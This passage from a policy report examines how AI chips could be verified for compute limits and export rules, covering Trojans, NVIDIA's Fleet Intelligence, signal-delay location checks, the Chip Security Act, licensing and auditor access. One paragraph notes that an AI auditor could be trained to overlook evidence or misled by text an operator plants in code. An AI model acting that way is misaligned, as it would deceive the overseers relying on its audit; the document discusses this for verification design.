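Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for claims about what chips have already done, but not for promises about the future. For example, a state might promise that for five years it will not use its chips to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a rival might accept the same limit. If the state withdrew in the second year, expelled the inspectors and removed the Guarantee Processors, the rival would learn nothing new from the broken seals. An enclosure that disabled the chips could still prevent the training, but it would have to withstand thousands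 of specialists working openly.

The two positions apply to different kinds of promise, so they conflict less than they seem to. Petrie and Aarne's development plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think would take 2 to 10 person-years and could be ready to use within one to three years. Under their plan, a separate project would develop an enclosure that can resist an open attack by a state.

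For an audit of past work, tamper evidence is probably enough if the device also erases its signing keys when someone opens it. Permanent disablement would add little, and it would give operators a new worry because a rival might find a way to trigger it remotely.

### How a device could contain a hidden function

Ansari considers states a less serious threat when they tamper with finished chips than when they insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. Security researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan.

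Thousands of engineers at many companies may work on a single chip, and designers often buy parts of the circuit from other firms. Any of those parts could contain a Trojan. A factory could also change the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without altering the visible wiring. Later, someone could replace the silicon inside the package. Cankaya and colleagues note that no update can repair such changes once the device is in use.

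An inspected state that helps design the hardware could plant a very specific weakness. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure vulnerable to one particular type of laser attack. Trojans are harder to find in larger and more complex chips, which is a strong argument for putting the checks in a small separate device instead of inspecting an entire GPU.

### Comparing sample chips with a published design

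Both sides could search the Guarantee Processor's published design for hidden functions. Its designers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for components that check firmware and protect keys. O'Gara and colleagues advise publishing only the checking mechanism, because details of the rest of the AI chip could help competitors and attackers.

An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check, the two sides could compare finished devices with the design:

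1. Both sides generate the layout of the circuits from the published code and confirm that they have the same result.
2. The factory registers the identity of every device in a batch.
3. A public random draw selects some devices, preferably including ones already in data centres.
4. A laboratory removes the layers of each selected chip one by one and photographs them under an electron microscope.
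5. Software compares the photographs with the layout.

Baker and colleagues say the last step is still a research problem. The process also destroys the evidence. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on a forum about secure hardware, discusses how to stop inspectors from inventing faults and how to prove which chip they examined once it can no longer use its key. One suggestion is to mix deliberately altered chips into the batch to test whether the inspectors can find them.

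If the factory altered every device, one good scan could reveal it. If it altered only 10 out of 10,000, a scan of 300 devices would have about a 26 per cent chance of including one. The altered devices would be more useful to a spy who could choose which data centres received them, so auditors and operators would both want samples from their own sites.

Even a perfect match would not settle whether an inspection can show that the keys inside a chip are trustworthy, a question raised in Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could forge reports without changing the chip's circuitry.

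### Programmable chips and majority voting

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits get their function only when someone loads a configuration. The manufacturer does not know in advance which part of the chip will hold the keys or check the signatures, so it is harder to place a useful Trojan. The user can also switch between configurations that do the same job in different ways. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure may make physical changes easier to find.

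However, both sides must be able to read the FPGA's configuration. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that configuration files usually have proprietary formats, which makes it hard to tell what each part does. An FPGA would therefore be much more useful if its configuration format and design software were public.

Another option is to buy three Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers, have them do the same calculations, and accept the majority result. This protects the auditor from false results better than it protects the operator from spying. If each device has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a Trojan, the chance that a majority are compromised is only 2.8 per cent. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27 per cent, and one may be enough to leak the operator's data or, as Petrie and Aarne warn, to sabotage the operator's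 work.

The three devices may not be independent either, since all three companies might use TSMC's factories.

### Watching the chips being made

Both sides could send observers to the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that anyone could compare the lists and notice an extra or missing device. Records could then track each device to the data centre. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), from the semiconductor industry association SEMI, reports that AMD is interested in similar records of where a chip came from, how it was built and whether anyone altered it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early version of the Guarantee Processor proposal, does not cover the security of the assembly chain.

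Factories have good reason to refuse. Cursor's *How non-disclosure agreements hinder chip research*, an article in a Dutch university magazine, explains that a leading factory could lose millions of euros a day if a competitor copied its process and took a tenth of its sales. Older factories have less to lose, and two already publish their manufacturing details. It would be easier to watch a Guarantee Processor being made in one of them, and the chip's larger features would make it easier to scan. But it might be too slow to encrypt data at the 800 gigabits per second of a modern network card.

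*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of checking a chip from design to manufacture and finds that none protects well enough alone. Cankaya and colleagues cite this finding, with reference to highly capable adversaries, to justify relying on optical splitters instead of a jointly trusted processor. Ilhan and colleagues instead recommend combining several methods, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would verify the chips, and data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets could make companies more willing to cooperate.

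Governments are starting to define levels of assurance for chips for their own purposes. On 25 August 2026, the National Security Agency released two reports on deliberate threats to custom chips, according to Rambus, a company that sells chip-security technology. One describes the first of three planned levels of assurance. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford expected to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026.

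### Can access to designs replace access to running chips?

Examining designs and sample chips reveals different things from examining chips in use. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) makes a related distinction between hardware Trojans, which are mainly a risk during early design and manufacture, and side-channel attacks, which are more common once a chip is in use.

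| Question | Designs and sample chips | Running chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does this type of device contain a hidden function? | The best evidence available, though some Trojans may escape | Weak evidence, because the function may stay inactive during a check |
| Has the operator altered this particular device? | No evidence | Good evidence, if an inspector can examine the case |
| What did the AI chip do in March? | No evidence | Good evidence, if a trusted device kept records |
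| Whose secrets are at risk? | The designer's and the factory's | The operator's |

Access to designs can't show what a chip did, so some access to running chips is still necessary. But if both sides have examined the Guarantee Processor and trust it, the device can read the AI chip's memory and the auditor needs to see only the certificate. Destroying a few hundred sample devices could then spare the operator from revealing the contents of 29,000 chips. The auditor would still have to visit the data centre to check the seals, but inspecting a case reveals much less than reading memory.

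A device that passed every inspection could later receive an update that makes it spy on the operator or ignore violations. Petrie and Aarne therefore want each device to reject updates unless enough of the parties, for example four out of five, have signed them. Small changes to a rule's settings might need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. Requiring many signatures would prevent one state from secretly adding a backdoor, but it would also let a few states block a fix for a security flaw.

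## What do manufacturers and governments get to see today?

The Guarantee Processor and its sealed case are still plans and prototypes. In December 2026, outsiders can check working AI chips mainly through ordinary monitoring software, and the newest rules that rely on it concern chips' locations. The software is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that NVIDIA announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA designed it to help data-centre owners find faulty, overheating or idle GPUs, but within a year it had become a tool for export control.

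### What Fleet Intelligence reads

The customer installs a program, called the agent, on each server. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects measurements but cannot change the server's settings. Its source code is public, and a customer can save a sample of the output to a local file to see what the agent would send. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1 per cent of the CPU's time.

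The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, amount of memory in use and error codes. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to how the agent works, also lists the state of the server's processor, memory, disks, network and operating system. None of these readings includes the contents of the GPU's memory, such as the model's weights or users' messages.

The readings could still reveal something about the work, because they include power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, four of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognise training. If the agent sent them to NVIDIA once a second, NVIDIA could probably recognise a customer's training runs. An auditor who only wants to know a chip's location does not need these readings.

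However, these readings are weak evidence against a dishonest operator. The agent runs on the operator's server, and an operator with full control of that server could feed the agent false numbers.

### What leaves the site, and who receives it

Sending data to NVIDIA is a choice built into the software. In offline mode the agent only writes files on the customer's own machine. For a customer who enrols in the cloud service, the process works like this:

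1. The agent streams its readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the customer views them on a dashboard. By default the service keeps them for 365 days, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, which describes an early version.
2. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects an attestation report, the signed record of firmware and settings described earlier, from each GPU.
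3. The agent sends the report to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.
4. The customer can download a report that lists its GPUs and the results of these checks.

Since version 1.5, customers can also request a copy of the inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. An export-control official could use the signature to confirm that the report came from NVIDIA's service and that the customer had not edited it afterwards. The signature would not show that the readings were accurate, because NVIDIA would be signing whatever the agent had sent.

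Attestation reports are much harder to fake, but the service can't collect them from every chip. When NVIDIA released the service, attestation worked on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and other Hopper chips got only monitoring, even though an H100 can sign attestation reports for confidential computing. NVIDIA later added still older chips such as the A100. Without attestation, a chip's identity depends on what the server's software reports, and even software that nobody has tampered with can report it wrongly. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which would have confused any inspector matching a list of chips to the machines in a building.

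NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The company collects anonymous fault data from its customers, which it wants to use to predict failures. The Commerce Department has a more limited role. NVIDIA's announcements describe a tool that helps customers prove things in an audit, and they mention no direct feed to the government.

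### The requirement of 30 November 2026

The service was optional at first. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Under the announcement of 30 November, NVIDIA will require the service for "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, so that these providers can verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

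By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, a total that includes chips from other manufacturers. The requirement should raise the share, but nobody outside NVIDIA can say by how much. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not announced when the rule starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. NVIDIA has also not explained how it will check location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). As announced, the requirement does not cover companies that buy chips for their own use.

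In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said he would gladly promise to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if that helped customers get approval for their GPUs. But he complained about the wider export rules, which added compliance requirements for customers who had already passed background checks.

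Those wider rules also cover customers in forbidden countries who rent chips in approved ones. A location check would miss these customers. In November the Bureau issued rules on such remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide. The Bureau now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Fleet Intelligence could help show that a rented GPU is in Malaysia, but identifying the renter requires the cloud company's customer records.

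### Locating a chip by signal delay

NVIDIA's software estimates a chip's location partly from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware. The principle is that of the timed challenge described earlier, in which the chip signs a random number from a server at a known place. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

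greatest distance = 200,000 × round-trip time in seconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server if the signal travels through optical fibre. The earlier limit of 1,500 kilometres assumed the speed of light in a vacuum. A cautious auditor would use the larger figure, because an operator could send the signal part of the way by radio, which travels through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

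Suppose the server is in Singapore. Sanya, on the southern coast of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal through fibre would need at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it would need more than 13. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out a data centre in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, provided the key is still inside the chip.

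The method is less useful near a border. Response times from two data centres 50 kilometres apart, one on each side, might differ by only half a millisecond, which ordinary variation in network traffic can hide. Cables also take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so a chip 300 kilometres away may appear to be as far as 1,000 kilometres away. Signing the reply takes time too, and every millisecond the auditor can't account for adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The auditor can reduce the error by repeating the test, keeping the fastest reply and using several servers.

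An operator can lengthen the delay but not shorten it. Holding back a reply makes the chip look farther from the server, which only makes the operator look worse. Relaying the messages through a computer near the server doesn't shorten the delay, because the random number still has to reach the chip and the signature still has to come back.

All of this requires only an identity key and something that will pass on a short message. The auditor doesn't have to see the chip's memory, its counters or the program it is running, and the chip could give the same kind of reply whether it is training a model or doing nothing.

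### Chips that don't reply

A chip can respond only if it is switched on and connected. A missing response therefore doesn't distinguish a chip that is in a warehouse or waiting for repair from one running offline in a smuggler's data centre. At the earlier estimate of 14 failures a day in a cluster of 29,000 chips, with a quarter of them permanent, about 100 chips a month would stop responding because they had broken, so someone who removed 20 and reported them as broken would not stand out.

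Fleet Intelligence keeps some records that could help an auditor. Version 1.8 added a chart of the share of machines online over the previous ten days. Customers can have machines removed from the dashboard automatically after a period offline, but the service logs these removals and still includes the machines in inventory reports. An auditor would want these records, along with the right to see the supposedly broken chips. NVIDIA could check those chips during its site visits if it visited the right places often enough.

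Chips that never enroll are a bigger problem for a tool that customers install themselves. A shell company can buy GPUs, ship them straight to a forbidden country and never run the agent, so nobody would see the chips stop replying. To find them, someone would have to compare a list of every chip sold with a list of those that have replied. NVIDIA's requirement for neoclouds only partly closes this gap.

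Extracting a chip's key would defeat the test, as the example of a second chip near the server showed. The attack may not be worthwhile for a smuggler who could avoid enrolling, but it would become more attractive if governments required every exported chip to reply.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress since May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The original version would have given the department 180 days to require location verification, using techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

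| Question | What the Act would do |
|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Require a mechanism for checking its location or keeping an inventory |
| Has someone diverted it or disabled the tracking? | Require companies to report this to the Commerce Department |
| Should chips have stronger safeguards? | Tell the department to study the question |
| What is the chip computing? | Nothing in the reported provisions |
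| Can the government switch it off? | Give no such power |

The mechanism need not involve the chip. The bill would accept inspections of a customer's site, formal declarations by companies, or signals that a chip sends when it connects, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. These methods differ widely in strength. An inspector can count the machines in a building but has to travel there. A smuggler's shell company could sign a false declaration as easily as a false order form. If the Commerce Department accepted declarations alone, the government would see little more than it does now, so the bill's effect depends heavily on the regulations that would follow.

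The bill is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and by 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited by Eastland. They said the text had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

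The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres. The two bills would work best together, since neither a chip's location nor its user alone is enough to show that an export complied with the rules.

### The dispute over feasibility

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the House sponsors, has long argued that the technology to track chips already exists. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But a regulator following chips through resellers in several countries has a harder job than Google, which owns the chips it tracks and has no reason to falsify its own data.

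In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America.

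The claim that location verification is infeasible is now hard to defend, at least for newer chips whose owners cooperate. NVIDIA has since ordered its customers to verify locations with a software tool, which it would hardly do if the tool couldn't verify them. The bill's original wording also required only techniques that were already feasible. A better objection is that the tool is untested. The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that customers can run it on a large scale, but NVIDIA has published no test of how often it would detect a chip that someone had deliberately moved.

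Automatic checks seem to be cheaper than inspections. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals from the chip would be the cheapest of the three mechanisms, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade. Once the software is in place, sending another challenge costs almost nothing, whereas each inspection needs people on site. Older chips without a usable signing key would still need inspections.

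People who disagree about tracking often disagree about how much smuggling there is. NVIDIA told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Supporters of the bill point to criminal cases such as one from March 2026, in which the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The known cases give only a lower limit on the total amount of smuggling, and better location data would help settle the argument.

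### Consent, kill switches and backdoors

NVIDIA's main public objection has been to kill switches, which would let someone else disable its chips remotely and are more intrusive than tracking. It argued against building them into its chips in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes its description of such a switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Supporters had compared a kill switch to the feature that helps people find a lost phone. NVIDIA replied that the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose whether to use it.

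Fleet Intelligence originally fitted NVIDIA's side of that distinction. When NVIDIA announced the service, it stressed that customers would choose whether to install it, that it could not alter a GPU's operation, and that NVIDIA GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The requirement for neoclouds weakens the claim that installation is voluntary, since a provider may now have to run the software to keep doing business with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's other claims still hold, because the agent is separate software that only reads data. The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch either, although Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require chips to have a licence to run.

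China objects to more than kill switches. After American politicians began calling for location checks, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether its products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security features, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A signed reply to a timed challenge would not create such a backdoor, because it reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is but gives the person asking no access to its memory. Still, a government might not want a rival to know even where its chips are. A foreign operator might also worry that US authorities could demand the year of power and utilisation records that NVIDIA's service keeps by default.

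NVIDIA has addressed some of these concerns by publishing the agent's source code, which lets customers see what the program collects and block it from sending anything else. But the regulator asked about the products themselves, and most of the firmware inside an NVIDIA GPU is still closed to outsiders.

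## How much access should auditors have, and on what conditions?

Fleet Intelligence collects temperatures and firmware versions and never reads a chip's memory. The proposed Guarantee Processor would read almost everything in the chip but release only a certificate, so auditors might learn less from it than NVIDIA learns from a year of power readings. An agreement therefore has to settle both how much the checking equipment reads and how much of that information people receive.

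Baker and colleagues describe a range of options for how much information the auditor's staff receive. Under the most restrictive, staff receive only a single yes or no about compliance. Under a middle option, they also receive a fixed amount of further information, such as which parts of the operator's declaration need a closer look. Under the least restrictive, they receive unlimited intermediate results and design new tests as they go.

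The size of the output limits what can leak. Terabytes could hold a large model's weights. A few kilobytes could hold an algorithm or some training data, and a single kilobyte could hold 31 secret 256-bit keys. Even yes-or-no answers add up, since 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility in a million. A limit on output should therefore cover the whole series of tests.

### Who reads the logs, and when

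Suppose a trusted device keeps a detailed log of a chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to use it, which fall at different points on the range:

| Arrangement | What the auditor's staff receive | What they could miss | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic certificate | A pass or fail, or a signed total | Any disguise the test's designers did not foresee | Very little per test |
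| Log opened after an incident | Nothing until the incident, then the log | Violations that cause no visible incident | Everything in the log, but rarely |
| Log released after a delay | The full log, some months late | Violations in progress | Older methods and past activity |
| Manual audit | The full log | Forbidden work that looks innocent | Current methods, and perhaps users' data |

A manual audit provides the most information but depends on the auditor's skill. Petrie and Aarne expect it to take experienced engineers a long time, especially when developers build their models in very different ways. An operator could also design forbidden work to look ordinary to these engineers.

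Delaying the release of logs protects a developer's newest methods. But with a delay of six months, the auditor would receive the first day's log from a 100-day training run about 80 days after the run ended. The operator should also give the auditor a hash of each day's log immediately, so that the auditor can detect any changes made to the log during the delay.

Petrie and Aarne compare a log opened only after an incident to an aircraft's "black box". Waiting for an incident suits rules about accidents better than limits on computation, because an oversized training run, unlike a crash, may not be obvious. Their device would hold a few months of logs, so the evidence might be gone before anyone had a reason to look for it.

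None of these arrangements would reveal work on a chip that has no such device.

### Arguments for deeper access

Some rules, such as a ban on searching for software flaws to exploit, are too vague for a pass-or-fail test. Aarne and Petrie (2025) add in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rules about the newest models have to describe technology that its developers do not yet fully understand.

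A fixed test also has to anticipate every form of cheating, while human auditors can follow up an odd result with unplanned questions. Until Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier, for example, it often missed programs designed to evade it. Someone would also have to investigate its false alarms.

These are good reasons for a person to examine the suspicious jobs, but not to read everything. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much intermediate information human auditors receive. In an extreme version, volunteers could examine the secrets and agree to remain physically isolated.

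An AI auditor could investigate in the same flexible way, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model on secure hardware at the operator's site to review the logs. The operator could then confirm that nothing else left the building. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be good enough for this. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so trust may now be the harder problem. Whoever supplied the model could have trained it to overlook certain evidence, and an operator could plant text in its own code to mislead the auditor.

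### Arguments for narrower access

A strict limit on output protects a model's weights better than it protects the developer's methods, because a valuable training technique might fit on a page. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two leading companies. An auditor who held the secrets of several companies would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

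Auditor access could also enable surveillance, because the chips process users' private messages. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail. She suggests requiring every request to pass through approved safety filters and logging software. Auditors would confirm that this software was running, but would not read anyone's chats.

Aarne and Petrie argue that their system would allow only "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", because the operator would know what each check revealed and could refuse it. But nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues think AI auditors could do the same. If refusing counts against the operator, the operator's main protection is a previously agreed limit on what the auditor may ask.

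Leaks could also speed up a race between developers by helping the slower ones catch up. However, O'Gara and colleagues describe a race that starts because nobody can check compliance, so each developer suspects its rivals of breaking the rules and fears falling behind if it obeys them. A check that confirms compliance without revealing methods would reduce both dangers, so the case for narrow access is strongest where such a check exists.

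### How far the Clipper chip is a precedent

The Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls. Every chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. An investigator with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

For this to work, the chip had to send a block of identifying data with each call, which the receiving chip verified using a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then make strongly encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt.

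NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites this history to argue against building remote controls into GPUs. It describes Clipper as a central weakness that adversaries could exploit and that damaged users' confidence. O'Gara and colleagues also treat it as a warning. But Clipper had no kill switch and gave the government only read access, and people still rejected it, so calling an audit device "read-only" will not be enough to reassure operators.

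Clipper gave access to the content of calls, and callers could not tell when someone was using that access. A signed reply about a chip's location gives no such access. A device that reads memory is more like Clipper, and would be very similar if its supplier could retrieve the data remotely. It would be much less like Clipper if its design were public and the operator controlled the only cable leading out of it. NVIDIA supports monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

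Blaze's discovery is just as relevant to auditors. Clipper's users had the chip that was meant to expose their communications, and they could experiment with it. An operator could do the same with an audit device.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. A higher level gives more confidence in the auditor's conclusion and usually requires more access:

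| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Testing a model for several weeks, with limited internal information | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate deception | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months with records of chip use, samples of training logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
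| AAL-3 | Several years with the models' internals, training data and detailed compute accounts | Compromised chips or monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, destructive tests of sample chips and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Neither level lets auditors reliably detect a secret training run, and that ability is the main thing chip access could add. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026 but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

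That date seems too early for any check built into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely enough.

In this scheme, higher levels provide more confidence but require more disclosure. At AAL-3, the auditor's staff can examine the models and training data. A company might accept that from a firm it has hired, especially if the auditors work on the company's premises and face penalties for leaks, but a state would be very unlikely to accept it from a rival. A treaty would need the confidence of AAL-4 while revealing far less to people than AAL-3 does, so the levels are a better guide for domestic audits than for treaties.

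### Licences and the power to stop a chip

Hardware that lets an auditor read a chip's state to find out what it has done could also let someone stop the chip, and so decide what it may do next. An operator who accepts being audited may therefore reasonably worry that someone could also stop its chips.

The usual proposal for stopping chips is offline licensing, in which a chip needs regular permission to keep working:

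1. An authority signs a licence for one particular chip. The licence allows a certain period of use or amount of computation, and can require a minimum version of the rules.
2. The operator delivers the licence to the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, and a one-way link can ensure that no data leaves by the same route.
3. The chip checks the signature and keeps track of its use with a secure clock or a cycle counter.
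4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another.

The authority could make each new licence depend on evidence that the operator had followed the rules. Smuggled chips would also stop working without new licences, even if nobody could find them.

If licences last 90 days, an operator that has just renewed them can complete 90 days of a 100-day training run before the authority can refuse to renew them. Daily licences would let the authority refuse within a day, but a brief failure at the licensing office could then halt a data centre. If a cycle counter sets the limit, an operator could also leave chips idle and save up their allowance for later.

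Whoever controls the signing key can stop chips by not renewing their licences. NVIDIA objects to kill switches partly because they create a single point of failure, and the same objection applies to licences. Aarne and Petrie mention a cruder alternative that is harder to abuse, in which a chip locks itself unless it is close enough to an approved server. The server's owner could shut down a region but could not single out one company within it.

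Baker and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which the operator keeps a few special chips that can license all the others, and the auditor monitors every message to and from them. The auditor knows which chips have permission to run but cannot withhold that permission. The operator would want spare licensing chips in a secure place, in case someone sabotaged the first set.

### Who should have to agree?

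Requiring several signatures can prevent one government from abusing a licensing system, but the number required determines how many governments must refuse to sign before a chip stops. Suppose five states can sign licences. If a chip needs only one signature, it stops only when all five refuse. If it needs three, three refusals are enough, and if it needs all five, any one state can stop it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of a group of major states. This would protect each state from its rivals and work against smugglers whom no government wants to help. It would not work against a member that broke the agreement, because that state could license its own chips. They also discuss the opposite arrangement, a mutual veto in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power. A state that was falling behind in AI could use the veto to negotiate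 for a slowdown or a share of the technology, but could also use it in an unrelated dispute.

Rule changes raise a similar problem. If a state found a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules, and had enough votes to block the repair, the rules would still bind its rivals. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, the rivals could respond by abandoning the limits too. Aarne and Petrie think this option would probably make a verification agreement more stable, unless a violation lasting a few hours could give the violator a decisive advantage.

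They also propose a minimum level of use that nobody could revoke, such as any work on a small cluster with slow outside connections. Petrie and Aarne warn that a flaw in these permissions might be impossible to fix without the users' cooperation.

### One compute limit in three settings

Suppose a rule forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and an operator has the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example. Checking the limit requires similar evidence everywhere, but what an auditor can justify collecting depends on who the auditor is.

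**A domestic regulator** could start with records that cloud companies already keep for billing. Ansari describes a proposal in which these companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Even in fast 8-bit arithmetic, reaching the limit would take at least 580,000 chip-days. The 29,000 chips would reach half the limit in 10 days and all of it in 20, so the regulator would have a warning long before the 100-day run ended. A customer who split the run equally among ten cloud companies would use only 290,000 chip-days at each, half the limit, so the regulator would have to combine their records.

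If a company owns its chips, the regulator could ask for signed cycle counts and the developer's own calculations. The regulator could justify reading detailed logs if these figures disagreed. It has little need for a kill switch, because it can go to court and send officials to the building.

**An export authority** might attach the same limit to chip sales abroad. It could reasonably ask for each chip's location, the cloud company's totals for each customer, and the name of any customer approaching the limit. Reading memory or full logs would be much harder to justify, since it would give one government access to the secrets of companies in another country. The authority can also block further sales. It has the strongest practical case for licences because its inspectors can't reach a smuggled chip. However, the host country would have to accept that a foreign government could switch off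 its data centres.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could make governments less likely to extend export controls to more countries. Some buyers might therefore accept more intrusive checks in return for easier access to chips.

**A rival state** cannot rely on the operator's invoices or on local courts. It would need to account for all the time on the known chips, link the work to particular models, and search for hidden chips. This could justify sealed devices that read the traffic between chips, or rerunning work on a cluster that both sides guard. But it would not justify letting the rival's staff see what those devices read. By default, the staff should receive only a single yes or no for the agreed period.

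The domestic regulator therefore needs the least from the hardware and can let its staff see the most. Rival states need the most from the hardware and can let each other's auditors see the least, which is unfortunate because Ansari finds that the hardware most needed for treaties is also the least developed.

### After an ambiguous result

The hardest cases will be those without a clear pass or fail. In the earlier example of disputed utilisation, the operator of the 29,000 chips claims 30 per cent, just under the limit, but the auditor suspects 45 per cent, which would exceed it.

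Baker and colleagues list several responses, in increasing order of cost and intrusion. Applied to this case, they might look like this:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** The operator may be able to show that faults or inefficient software slowed the run. Arms-control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts to settle such questions early.
2. **Investigate the doubtful part.** The auditor has more segments of the run replayed and measures their utilisation. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount all the material at a facility.
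3. **Release more information.** The trusted equipment gives a more detailed answer, or people examine the operator's declarations directly. The operator's own employees could go first, and the auditor's staff would read the code only as a last resort.
4. **Pause the chips.** This could stop a suspected violation while the investigation continues. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 29,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million a day.
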